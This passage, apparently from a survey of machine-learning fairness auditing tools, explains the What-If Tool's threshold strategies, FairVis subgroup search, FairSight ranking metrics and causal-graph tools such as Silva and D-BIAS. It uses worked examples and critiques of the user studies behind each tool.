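- *Equal accuracy* equalises the share of correct decisions.

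For demographic parity, the tool tries each threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for one group. For every other group, it finds the threshold whose approval rate is closest to the first group's. It then keeps the combination with the lowest cost.

The bank from the earlier example shows how the results differ. Suppose its model gives only six different scores to the 100 men and 100 women:

| Score | Creditworthy men | Other men | Creditworthy women | Other women |
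|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 38 |

The bank approves everyone at or above the threshold. A shared threshold of 0.7 gives the same decisions as in the earlier example, with 24 errors. Every other shared threshold produces more. At a cost ratio of 1, the five strategies give these results:

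| Strategy | Threshold, men | Threshold, women | Men approved | Women approved | TPR, men | TPR, women | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 24 |
| Group thresholds | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 | 47 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 21 |
| Demographic parity | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 26 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.7 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 22 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 24 |

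Choosing the equal accuracy option changes nothing, because the original model already classified 88% of men and 88% of women correctly. A bank that relied on this option would still refuse creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. The cost ratio can matter as much as the strategy. At a ratio of 4, the single threshold rises to 0.9, and the bank refuses 26 more creditworthy applicants to avoid seven bad loans.

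### Two definitions of equal opportunity

Wexler and colleagues describe equal opportunity as similar percentages of correct predictions among people whom the model *predicts* to be positive, which is predictive parity. The standard definition, from the 2016 paper they cite, compares true positive rates, which are the percentages of correct predictions among people who *are* positive. Weinberger, who was a writer in residence at Google PAIR, mixes the two definitions in *Playing with AI Fairness*, where he explains the five buttons as five experts arguing over a mortgage lender's model. His fourth expert wants the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy men and women, but his fifth describes that rule as making approvals wrong equally often for both.

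The software apparently follows the standard definition. In the guide *Building ML models for everyone*, Google engineer Robinson (2019) writes that the button ensures equal true positive rates. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive demonstration that inspired the feature, uses the same definition.

Both definitions lead to the same thresholds in the bank's case, but only by coincidence. They give very different results for COMPAS, which roughly meets the paper's definition because its higher-risk labels were about equally reliable for black and white defendants. But it clearly fails the standard test, because among defendants who reoffended, it had given that label to a much larger share of black defendants than of white defendants.

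### The dispute over separate thresholds

In Google PAIR's tutorial, demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, so that the model selects 16% of each group. If the scores decided loans, the bank would refuse a man who scored 0.77 and approve a woman who scored 0.12. Weinberger's first expert argues that when a lender can approve only a limited number of applications, this sort of outcome means a qualified man loses his place to a less qualified woman.

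Separate thresholds may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex. Google PAIR's own *Measuring Fairness* says that in some contexts different thresholds for different populations "might not be acceptable".

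The reply is that a shared threshold is fair only if the same score means the same risk for everyone. Weinberger's second expert points out that maternity leave leaves gaps in women's work histories, which may lower their scores. Among the bank's applicants who scored 0.6, four of the five women are creditworthy but only one of the six men is. A threshold of 0.7 for everyone turns away creditworthy women whom the model underrates, and lowering the women's threshold to 0.6 corrects this.

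This argument justifies some adjustments better than others. To reach demographic parity, the bank also has to approve the ten women who scored 0.4, only three of whom are creditworthy. The other seven may be worse off with a loan. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that default is costly to borrowers as well as lenders.

The reply also does not settle the legal problem, since the bank would still be treating applicants differently by sex. The bank could instead use the sliders to locate the problem and then fix the score, perhaps by recording parental leave separately from unemployment, so that one threshold works for everyone. Google PAIR also lists better training data and changes to the training procedure as alternatives to adjusting thresholds.

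### Intended users and user studies

Wexler and colleagues first intended the What-If Tool for data journalists, activists and civil society groups. Because the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, user tests led them to focus instead on people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers.

The technical requirements are considerable. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* explains that to use the tool in TensorBoard, a user has to run the model on a server and supply the data in TensorFlow's own file format. Users can also load a plain CSV file that already contains the model's scores, but then they cannot edit records, because there is no model to rerun. An activist who obtained only a bank's decisions therefore could not use the tool's most distinctive feature. The interface keeps the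 data in the memory of the user's own computer, which is an advantage for a bank. A typical laptop could handle about 100,000 records of tabular data.

While developing the What-If Tool over 15 months, Wexler and colleagues studied four teams and eight individuals at Google who were already building TensorFlow models. The participants connected an early version of the tool to their own models, thought aloud as they explored, and used it at work for two to three weeks before being interviewed. After the release, five machine-learning novices brought their own data to a workshop, and over 70 members of the local data science community attended another at Harvard.

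Originally, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users found this confusing, so Wexler and colleagues made the design less interactive, replacing the dots in that tab with confusion matrices and ROC curves. They also added explanations throughout the interface because many users had never seen a partial dependence plot or a counterfactual. These studies improved the design but did not measure whether people judged a model's fairness more accurately with the tool than without it.

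### What users found with it

Wexler and colleagues report three case studies, and in two of them users found ordinary programming errors. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records and a model already in use. The partial dependence plot for a feature the researcher expected to matter was flat for every record, because a bug was keeping that feature from reaching the model. A software engineer at the same company or a similar one compared two models that predicted a health measurement. The first model's predictions were almost always higher, because faulty code had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

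Only the third case concerned fairness. A group of MIT students studied stop-and-frisk encounters by the Boston police, using over 150,000 records from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to imitate the officers' decisions to search or frisk someone. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual was identical apart from the date, the time and the officer. The students had not planned to study individual officers, but they concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

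The distance formula makes that ranking less certain. If 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance, so the search would return matches that differed in officer before any that differed in race. The matches indicate that changing the officer could flip a prediction, but they don't establish that the officer mattered most.

The students also used the equal opportunity strategy and found that their model put Asian people at a significant disadvantage and black people at a slight one. The "true outcome" was whether an officer had searched or frisked the person, so equal true positive rates would mean that the model matched officers' decisions to search or frisk equally well for each group, whether or not those decisions were justified.

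### Status in 2026 and a successor for language models

Google no longer develops the What-If Tool. The latest release, version 1.8.1, came out on 12 October 2021, according to RepositoryStats. In November 2022 a developer replied to a request on the tool's Google Groups forum, *What-If Tool*, that there were "no plans to add new features such as this". In 2023 TensorBoard 2.12.3 began redirecting users of the "unsupported" plugin to another Google tool, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), according to TensorBoard's *Releases* page. The code is still public, and its last change was in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. TensorFlow's instructions for the plugin were still online in June 2026, but anyone who follows them in a recent version of TensorBoard will end up in LIT.

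A small team at Google is actively developing LIT, according to Google PAIR's *The Learning Interpretability Tool*. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the tool for improving prompts to large language models and suggests involving non-technical teams. Users edit a prompt, rerun the model and see which parts of the prompt most influenced the response. As in the What-If Tool, they change an input and compare the results. The What-If Tool's threshold strategies cannot be applied as easily, because a written answer has no single score on which to set a threshold.

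## FairVis: searching for disadvantaged subgroups

A model can approve men and women at the same rate, and black and white people at the same rate, yet refuse everyone in one combination of sex and race. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves all black men and white women and refuses all black women and white men. If the four groups are equally common, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so the statistical parity difference is zero on both attributes.

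With two attributes, an auditor can check every combination by slicing the data in the What-If Tool. The table shows how quickly the task grows with each added attribute for a dataset of 6,167 defendants, the size of the COMPAS data in IBM's comparison. The third column also counts broader groups that don't specify every attribute, such as all women charged with a felony.

| Attributes | Full combinations | All groups | Average people per full combination |
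|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 values) | 2 | 2 | 3,084 |
| Sex, race (6) | 12 | 20 | 514 |
| Sex, race, age band (3) | 36 | 83 | 171 |
| Sex, race, age band, felony or misdemeanour | 72 | 251 | 86 |

Calculating ten metrics for each of the 251 groups gives 2,510 numbers to inspect. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents a web-based tool for finding disadvantaged subgroups. Users can define the subgroups they already suspect are disadvantaged, and an algorithm suggests others.

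### The four panels

FairVis handles only tabular data and models that choose between two classes. The table must include each person's features, the model's prediction and the true outcome.

The left panel shows how each feature's values are distributed and lets users create subgroups. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates a subgroup for every combination of their values, while ticking particular values creates a single subgroup, such as white women.

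The central panel compares these groups on up to ten metrics, including accuracy, precision and the false positive rate. Each metric has a *strip plot*, a horizontal scale that shows each group as a short line and marks the average for the whole dataset. When the user hovers over a group in one plot, FairVis highlights it in all the others, which makes it easy to spot a group that does well on one metric and badly on another.

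In the panel on the right, users click on one group to pin it and hover over another to compare the two groups' metrics, features and shares of positive and negative true outcomes. These shares help explain misleading figures, such as high accuracy for a group in which nearly all true outcomes are negative.

The bottom panel shows the suggested subgroups, which the user can sort by any metric to see the worst results first. It can also list groups similar to the pinned one.

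### How FairVis finds and describes subgroups

A data scientist has to run the clustering script before loading the data, so a lay person could not produce the suggestions unaided. The method has four steps:

1. The script turns each feature into a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each value. A white woman has a 1 under "white" and "female" and a 0 under every other race and sex.
2. An algorithm called K-means sorts the records into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats. The user chooses K. A small K gives large, loosely defined groups, and a large K gives small, more uniform ones.
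3. For each cluster, FairVis identifies the features on which its members are most alike.
4. It calculates the fairness metrics for each cluster.

The third step uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a group is spread over a feature's values. For cluster k and feature i, the formula is

S(k, i) = −Σᵥ [N(k, v) / N(k)] × log [N(k, v) / N(k)]

where N(k) is the number of people in the cluster and N(k, v) the number with value v. If everyone has the same value, the entropy is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a cluster that is 99% male has an entropy of 0.08 for sex, and one that is half male has an entropy of 1. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, each with its most common value.

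However, a feature can have low entropy in a cluster without distinguishing that cluster from the rest of the dataset. If nearly everyone in a dataset was born in the United States, country of birth will have low entropy in almost every cluster. Users can check for this in the left panel, where FairVis draws the group's distribution over that of the whole dataset.

To find similar groups, FairVis compares distributions one feature at a time and adds up the differences:

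D(k, k′) = Σ_f JS(G(k, f) ‖ G(k′, f))

G(k, f) is the distribution of feature f in group k. JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which equals the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If one group is 90% female and the other 50%, their average is 70% female, and sex adds 0.88 − (0.47 + 1.00)/2 ≈ 0.15 to the distance.

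This measure is too crude for comparing two groups the user has defined by exact values, because each feature either matches completely or not at all. For such groups, FairVis looks for those that differ in only one or two values but have very different results. For example, if white women and white men had very different error rates, sex would be worth investigating.

The clustering uses neither the predictions nor the true outcomes, so users can rank the same clusters by any metric. Slice Finder, an earlier algorithm, searches specifically for groups on which the model's training loss is high. However, a badly treated group does not always form a cluster. If black women in a dataset differ widely in age, occupation and education, K-means may scatter them over many clusters, and none of the suggestions will reveal the problem.

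### The recidivism example

Cabrera and colleagues demonstrate FairVis with an imagined data scientist who examines the COMPAS data. She counts scores above 4 as predictions of reoffending and creates a subgroup for every combination of race and sex. Accuracy ranges from about 50% to 100% across these groups. She cares most about false positives, people labelled risky who were not arrested again, and finds that African-American men have the highest rate, 43% compared with an average of about 29%.

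She then compares them with white men. Almost 60% of the African-American men were arrested again, versus just over 40% of the white men. This difference in base rates would lead a model to label more African-American men as risky, but she judges the gap in false positive rates too large for base rates to explain and decides the model needs changing.

So far she has confirmed what ProPublica had already reported. She then sorts the suggested subgroups by false positive rate. The first few consist mainly of African-American men, but the fifth consists mainly of white women charged with felonies. It has 249 members and a false positive rate of 39%. ProPublica's figure for white defendants as a whole was only 23%, so an audit by race alone would not have drawn attention to these women. She considers whether the rate is high because the group was too small to influence training or because the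 model is too simple to separate its members.

Cabrera and colleagues did not test FairVis with users. Their evidence is this example and a similar one about predicting income. They did not check whether the suggested groups match those that users consider important, and left that to future work.

### Noise and false alarms

The 39% rests on fewer people than the size of the group suggests. Only people who were not arrested again can be false positives, and they make up about 55% of the 249, or 137 people. The standard error of the rate is

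√(0.39 × 0.61 / 137) ≈ 0.042

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.39 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or 31% to 47%. The average of 29% lies just outside it.

But the data scientist had not chosen this group beforehand. She sorted all the clusters and looked at the worst, and some cluster will always look bad by chance. If a model treated 20 groups identically and an auditor tested each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the 251 groups in the table, the auditor should expect about 13 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 clusters, the interval for the white women's group widens to 26% to 52%, which includes the average. The finding is worth following up but does not establish that the model treats this group worse. The evidence for African-American men is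 stronger because she suspected that result in advance.

Kearns and colleagues point out that if any set of people can count as a group, every imperfect model is unfair to the group it misclassifies. They recommend considering only groups defined by simple rules. The amount of data needed to estimate averages for all these groups then grows with the number of attributes rather than the much larger number of groups. This makes a broad search feasible in a large dataset, but rates within small groups remain noisy.

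FairVis addresses noise with a slider that hides groups below a chosen size. This would remove the least reliable results, such as those for a group of 44 married women in the income example. Fewer than 20% of them have a positive true outcome, so their true positive rate depends on at most eight people. However, the slider does not correct for the number of comparisons, and it can hide the people an intersectional audit is meant to protect. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) says that neglecting small subgroups is inadequate for mitigating intersectional bias, but that there is still merit in evaluating every group that can be evaluated.

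Showing a subgroup's result with its uncertainty is better than hiding the subgroup. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, gives a confidence interval for every result and selects which subgroups to display by combining the size of the disparity with its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced it. Very small groups still need special methods. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is unreliable for them.

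Another safeguard is to search for groups in one part of the data and measure them in another. For the white women's group, this would make the estimate imprecise. If the auditor set aside a fifth of the records for measurement, those records would include only about 27 of the 137 people in the cluster who were not arrested again, and even the uncorrected interval would run from roughly 21% to 57%.

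### Whether a cluster is a group that people recognise

The description "white women charged with felonies" lists the cluster's most common values but does not define the cluster. Some members may be men, and some white women with felony charges may be in other clusters. The data scientist could create the exact group in the left panel and check whether its false positive rate is also high. In the example, she starts looking for causes without this check.

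A later experiment suggests this check matters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs on which a model often failed to detect an object. The students described the kind of photograph they thought caused the failures. The researchers then tested the model on other photographs that fitted each description, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

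For sets chosen by two search algorithms, 49% and 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 35% for random errors. Only the better algorithm did significantly better than random. How well a description fitted the displayed photographs barely predicted whether it was correct, and for 75% of the algorithms' sets, the three students who saw the set did not all describe the same problem. FairVis users have less to guess because the panel names the feature values, but they can make the same mistake of generalizing from a sample of errors to a whole group.

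### Searching for rules instead of clusters

Later tools avoid this ambiguity by searching for groups with exact definitions. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds an interface to Slice Finder that draws each problematic group as a circle. Larger circles represent more people, and darker circles indicate a larger prediction error relative to the model as a whole. A second layout links groups that share many members, so users can see when several apparent problems involve mostly the same people. Users can also set a minimum group size with a slider.

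To keep the groups easy to interpret, it defines them by at most two features, so it could not report white women charged with felonies, a group defined by three. Its default measure also combines all kinds of error, so an auditor concerned about wrongful detention would need to look at false positives separately.

Four data scientists and engineers from Fiddler AI, which helped develop Visual Auditor, each tried the tool for an hour. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.75 for helping them understand model bias and 5.50 for ease of use. These ratings are opinions from a very small group with ties to the project, and the study did not check whether the participants' conclusions about the models were right.

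*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) made it practical to search for longer rules in larger datasets. With 100 two-valued features, there are over 1.3 million possible rules of up to three features. Divisi samples 100 records by default and considers only rules that fit at least one of them. It keeps the most promising single-feature rules, adds a second feature to each, keeps the best again, and adds a third. Users can switch off part of a rule and immediately see how the error rate changes. Divisi searches one part of the data and calculates the figures it displays from another.

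Thirteen data scientists tested Divisi on an airline survey. They found unexpected patterns, and several were surprised that flight delays were not a prominent source of dissatisfaction. Five wondered whether some of the features reflected chance or spurious correlations, which the interface gave them no way to assess. Sivaraman and colleagues did not compare Divisi with another tool, so the study does not show that Divisi leads to better conclusions.

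Even a real disparity in a subgroup may not come from the combination of its features. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of older men, 20% of younger men, 20% of older women and 30% of younger women, and the four groups are equally large. Being female adds ten percentage points and being young adds ten, with no extra penalty for being both. Divisi's "interaction effect" divides a subgroup's rate by the highest rate among the broader groups that contain it. For younger women this is 30% divided by 25%, or 1.2. Divisi treats any value above 1 as a sign that both features matter, which is true here even though they only matter separately.

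In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) instead compare each subgroup's result with the one predicted by adding the separate effects of attributes such as age and gender. They conclude that these separate effects alone can account for much of the intersectional bias reported in audits of language models, though a small set of genuine interactions remains. Younger women are refused most often whether or not age and gender interact, but the bank would look for the cause in different places.

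### Finding groups without demographic data

Clustering has an advantage when the protected attribute is missing from the data. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on a system that the Dutch education agency used to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. The system scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

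Their tool repeatedly splits the cluster in which the audited outcome varies most. It found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014, without using any data on their origins. The researchers then estimated the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster from official statistics:

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
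| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Holstege and colleagues kept 20% of the data for testing and applied the Bonferroni correction. In their simulations, these precautions prevented false alarms but made real differences harder to detect. With over 40,000 students in the test data, the differences between clusters were still far too large to be due to chance.

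The tool has a web application for people who do not program, but interpreting its output takes knowledge of the setting. It describes the third cluster as students who are more often in vocational education and live closer to their parents. Most of them do not have a non-European background, and the description does not mention migration. Without the official statistics, a user would have had to know or suspect that vocational education and living closer to parents were related to migration.

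## FairSight, Silva and D-BIAS: rankings and causal graphs

A subgroup search can show that a model treats some people badly, but not why. The metrics described so far also assume yes-or-no decisions, whereas a university or lender that can accept only a fixed number of applicants often ranks them and accepts those at the top. Researchers have built prototypes to address both gaps. FairSight audits rankings, Silva draws a graph of how attributes influence one another, and D-BIAS lets users edit such a graph and generates altered data to match.

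### Measuring fairness in a ranking

Ahn and Lin (2019), in *FairSight*, present a tool for data scientists who need to select the best k of n candidates. The podcast Data Stories gives school admissions as an example. An audit has four steps:

1. The user chooses a protected attribute, the features and an algorithm. Charts show how each feature's values differ between the two groups, which helps to identify features that could stand in for sex or race.
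2. FairSight trains the model and ranks everyone by predicted score. The user sets k with a slider.
3. The user compares three views: a map that places people with similar features close together, a grid that shows how far the model has pulled each pair of people apart, and the ranked list. If men and women already form separate clusters on the map, part of the problem lies in the data.
4. The user removes a feature, switches to a fairness-aware algorithm or re-ranks the list, and runs the model again. A table compares all the runs.

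To compare groups, FairSight gives each group a score based on its qualified members among the top k:

group score = Σ yᵢ × (n − rᵢ) / n

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i is truly qualified and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the person's rank. FairSight divides the protected group's score by the other group's, so 1 means parity. Suppose a bank can lend to four of ten applicants, and the top four are two men followed by two women, all creditworthy. The men score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the women 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, a ratio of 0.76, even though the bank lends to two of each. The order matters less in longer lists. With 45 places and 250 applicants, the weights fall only from 0.996 to 0.82.

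The ratio does not adjust for the size of the groups. If women make up a fifth of equally qualified applicants, a ranking that ignores sex will produce a ratio of about 0.25. Ahn and Lin warn that their chart of the ranking can look unfair in such cases, and the same caution applies to the ratio.

### A person's nearest neighbours

For individuals, FairSight checks whether people with similar features end up close together in the ranking. It finds the four people most similar to person i and calculates

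rNN(i) = 1 − (1/4) Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / n

A value of 1 means all five people have practically the same rank. The measure resembles AIF360's consistency metric, but compares ranks instead of yes-or-no decisions. A signed version, called the gain, shows whether the person ranks above or below the neighbours.

In Ahn and Lin's example, an imagined credit analyst examines 250 people from the German credit data, half of them women. One woman has an rNN of 0.67, so she is on average about 82 places away from her neighbours, the people like her. Her gain is −0.13. The published formula for the gain cannot produce a negative number, but the figure makes sense as an average signed difference, which would put her about 32 places below her neighbours on average. On that reading, the two figures together imply that at least one neighbour ranks well below her.

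A table compares her features with her neighbours' averages. She differs mainly in her job, being married and having no checking account. The analyst removes marital status from the model because nearly all the men in this dataset are single and most of the women are married or divorced. Removing it also changes who counts as similar, since FairSight measures similarity on the features the user has selected. A model can therefore do well on this measure while relying on features that put most women at a disadvantage, as long as it ranks those women close together.

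The group ratio starts at 0.30. It rises to 0.53 after the analyst removes sex and marital status, and to about 0.6 after she also removes checking account status, which lenders might consider a legitimate qualification. A training method based on counterfactual fairness then raises it to 1.26. Ahn and Lin present this as an improvement, but women now have the advantage, and the ratio is just above Aequitas's usual limit of 1.25.

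Ahn and Lin compared FairSight with the What-If Tool by having 20 people, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, use both. On the nine questions that both tools could answer, participants were right 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool. An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen, such as a fairness score. The result is good evidence that FairSight makes such information easier to find, but the study did not test whether participants drew better conclusions from it. The questions also followed the framework on which Ahn and Lin had based FairSight.

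### How software learns a causal graph

FairSight can flag marital status as a stand-in for sex, but it does not trace how sex affects the outcome through other attributes. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) illustrates the need for this with graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of men and 30% of women, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Statisticians who accounted for department found a small bias in favour of women.

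A *causal graph* represents each attribute as a node. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y. Nobody can run an experiment that changes people's sex, so *causal discovery* algorithms infer the arrows from patterns in existing records. Consider 200 invented people with two occupations:

| | Managers | Managers with high income | Clerks | Clerks with high income | All with high income |
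|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 30 | 40 | 4 | 34 |
| Women | 30 | 15 | 70 | 7 | 22 |

The PC algorithm, which D-BIAS uses, would process these records as follows:

1. It connects every pair of attributes: sex and occupation, occupation and income, sex and income.
2. It removes the edge between any two attributes that are statistically independent, either overall or among people who are alike in other respects. Men have high incomes more often than women, but within each occupation the rates are equal: 50% for managers and 10% for clerks. The algorithm therefore removes the edge between sex and income.
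3. It looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the remaining edges. If two attributes were unrelated overall but became related among people in the same occupation, both arrows would have to point to occupation.

Step 3 does not determine the directions here, because both sex → occupation → income and income → occupation → sex fit the records. A person has to rule out the second path on the grounds that people have a sex before they have a job.

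Once the arrows are in place, the user can calculate how much the path contributes. Being male raises the chance of being a manager by 30 percentage points, and being a manager raises the chance of a high income by 40. The product, 0.30 × 0.40, is 12 percentage points, which is the entire gap between 34% and 22%. A pay audit that compared men and women only within the same occupation would find no gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why fewer women are managers, which the graph does not show. Women may have preferred other work, or the employer may have passed them over for promotion.

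### Silva: following a path from sex to the outcome

*Silva* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal graph, which it learns with the Tetrad software library. The user selects attributes, marks some as sensitive, and follows the arrows in the graph. Silva suggests related attributes to examine next. For each set of attributes the user saves, it trains three kinds of model and charts five fairness metrics for each model, so the user can check whether a suspicious path in the graph coincides with a measurable gap.

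In Yan and colleagues' example, a government analyst expects sex to directly affect predictions of reoffending. The graph instead has an arrow from sex to the number of prior offences, and another from prior offences to reoffending. This draws the analyst's attention to the criminal record, which a comparison of men and women would not have done. The graph does not show how strong each influence is, and two participants in the user study asked for that information.

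Yan and colleagues intended Silva for inexperienced users as well as data scientists. They recruited 33 people and analysed results from 30, all university students. Fifteen were novices with no experience of fairness analysis, and the other 15 were skilled participants with at least a working knowledge of machine learning. In a 50-minute session, each participant used Silva on one dataset and AI Fairness 360 on another. One task was to find bias in predictions of income from US census records, and the other was to decide whether Berkeley's admissions were biased.

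The researchers compared participants' answers with the biases established by earlier research. They used the *F-score*, which combines the share of reported biases that were real with the share of real biases that participants reported. If the real biases concerned sex and race, a participant who named sex, age and marital status would score 0.40. The average was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360, a statistically significant difference. Unlike the studies of FairVis's successors, this one checked users' conclusions. However, the tasks suited Silva, because AI Fairness 360 measures gaps and the Berkeley question is about the cause of one.

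Skilled participants did slightly better than novices, but the difference was not significant. Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that Silva works for both groups. With only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Students who have not studied fairness are also still far from typical lay people.

*Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) reports a follow-up study by the same team, in which 12 undergraduates thought aloud while using two of three tools: Silva, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool. Two of the eight who used Silva misread its causal graph, did poorly and became frustrated. The researchers noted that more skilled participants were more likely to interpret the graph correctly. Participants again made fewer mistakes with Silva than with the other tools. Six of the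 eight rated the graph highly but preferred the other tool they had tried, because Silva took more effort. Recruiters and job seekers who tested FairAware, a later prototype, made little use of its causal graph.

### D-BIAS: editing the graph and the data

When Nakao and colleagues showed a causal graph to loan officers, one asked whether gender could be removed from it. D-BIAS allows this. Its users work in two stages that involve different kinds of judgement.

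In the *refine* stage, the user corrects the causal graph to match reality. Ghai and Mueller demonstrate this on 3,000 people from the census data. The PC algorithm left seven edges without a direction and drew an arrow from marital status to sex. Ghai and Mueller set the missing directions and reversed that arrow, since marriage cannot change a person's sex at birth. After each change, D-BIAS shows whether the graph fits the data better or worse. This helps catch some mistakes, but not a wrong arrow between variables like sex and occupation, where both directions fit about equally well.

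In the *debias* stage, the user decides which influences are unfair and weakens or deletes them. Ghai and Mueller found four paths from sex to income. They deleted the arrows from sex to marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. They kept the arrow from hours to income because they considered it fair for people who work longer hours to earn more.

D-BIAS then generates new values for every attribute to which an edited arrow points, and for everything further along the path. It copies the other columns unchanged. The formula for each new value is

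new value = intercept + Σ [α × β × x + (1 − α) × β × r]

The sum runs over the attributes with arrows pointing to the one being replaced. β is the strength of an arrow, and x is the person's actual value. α is 1 for an untouched arrow and 0 for a deleted one. r is drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and spread as x.

For example, if women work an average of 36 hours a week and men 42, β is 6. Deleting the arrow gives everyone 36 + 6r hours, so sex no longer makes a difference. Halving the arrow's strength shrinks the average gap to three hours. D-BIAS then rescales the column to resemble the original distribution and recalculates income from the new hours. The formula discards how far each person is from the average, so a woman who works 60 hours a week may have 38 in the altered data. The records no longer describe real people and are useful only for training a model.

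In the census example, the share of women with a high income rose from 12% to 21%. The table compares D-BIAS with the simpler approach of removing the sex column before training:

| | Sex column removed | D-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in share with high income | 19.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Gap in false negative rate | 18.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 22.5 points | 1.9 points |
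| Accuracy | 82% | 75% |

Ghai and Mueller call the loss of accuracy slight. But only about a quarter of the people in the sample have a high income, so a rule that predicted a low income for everybody would also be right about 75% of the time while missing every high earner.

Eight graduate students and two software engineers tested D-BIAS and compared it with a mock-up of an automatic tool in the style of AI Fairness 360. All ten completed five set tasks with D-BIAS, including identifying stand-ins for a protected attribute, with a moderator available to help. They rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, and lower for ease of use and mental effort. Ghai and Mueller programmed the mock-up to display the best results D-BIAS could achieve, so that differences in performance would not affect the ratings. The study therefore measured how people felt about having control,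 and could not show whether their edits produced fairer data than an algorithm would.

### When the graph is wrong

A graph learned from existing records can be wrong, and a user who corrects it may substitute personal beliefs for facts. These risks are the main objection to these tools.

Small samples can hide an influence, because the PC algorithm removes an edge whenever its test fails to detect a relationship. Suppose 12 of the 30 women managers in the earlier example had high incomes, instead of 15. Their rate would be 40%, compared with 50% for men, but with so few people the difference would not be statistically significant. The algorithm would still remove the edge between sex and income, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the employer pays men and women in the same job equally.

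Missing attributes can create false edges because the algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of any two attributes. Ghai and Mueller tested this with artificial hiring records in which scholastic aptitude affected both test scores and grades. When they left aptitude out of the data, the algorithm wrongly drew an edge between test scores and grades.

Sampling can also create misleading links in a causal graph. In the COMPAS data, white defendants were older on average than black defendants, and the algorithm drew an arrow between age and race. The census data may contain a similar error with larger consequences. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) estimated the direct effect of sex on income in that dataset at 0.025 and the effect through marital status at 0.175, and concluded that the discrimination was indirect.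 Ghai and Mueller attribute the link between sex and marital status to sampling, because most men in their sample are married and most women are single. If they are right, the larger effect depends on who was sampled. A model would still learn the pattern, but the best remedy would be a more representative sample.

Different algorithms can also produce different graphs from the same records. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three on the census data and obtained graphs that differed substantially in their edges, directions and paths to income. It recommends distinguishing an algorithm's failure to find a path from evidence that no influence exists. In a study of heart failure, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) found that the PC algorithm recovered only 7 of the 27 links in a benchmark graph and added 4 that were not in it. The estimated direct effect of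 the protected attribute was −6.9% with the benchmark graph and +3.2% with a learned one, although neither was distinguishable from zero. An auditor could at least run several algorithms and treat any path that appears in only one graph as a guess.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that learned graphs can be counter-intuitive, and suggest further statistical tests and more user involvement. Ghai and Mueller likewise rely on users to correct the algorithm, as they did when they deleted the edge between age and race. This works for obvious errors, but few users could tell from experience whether sex affects income directly or only through occupation.

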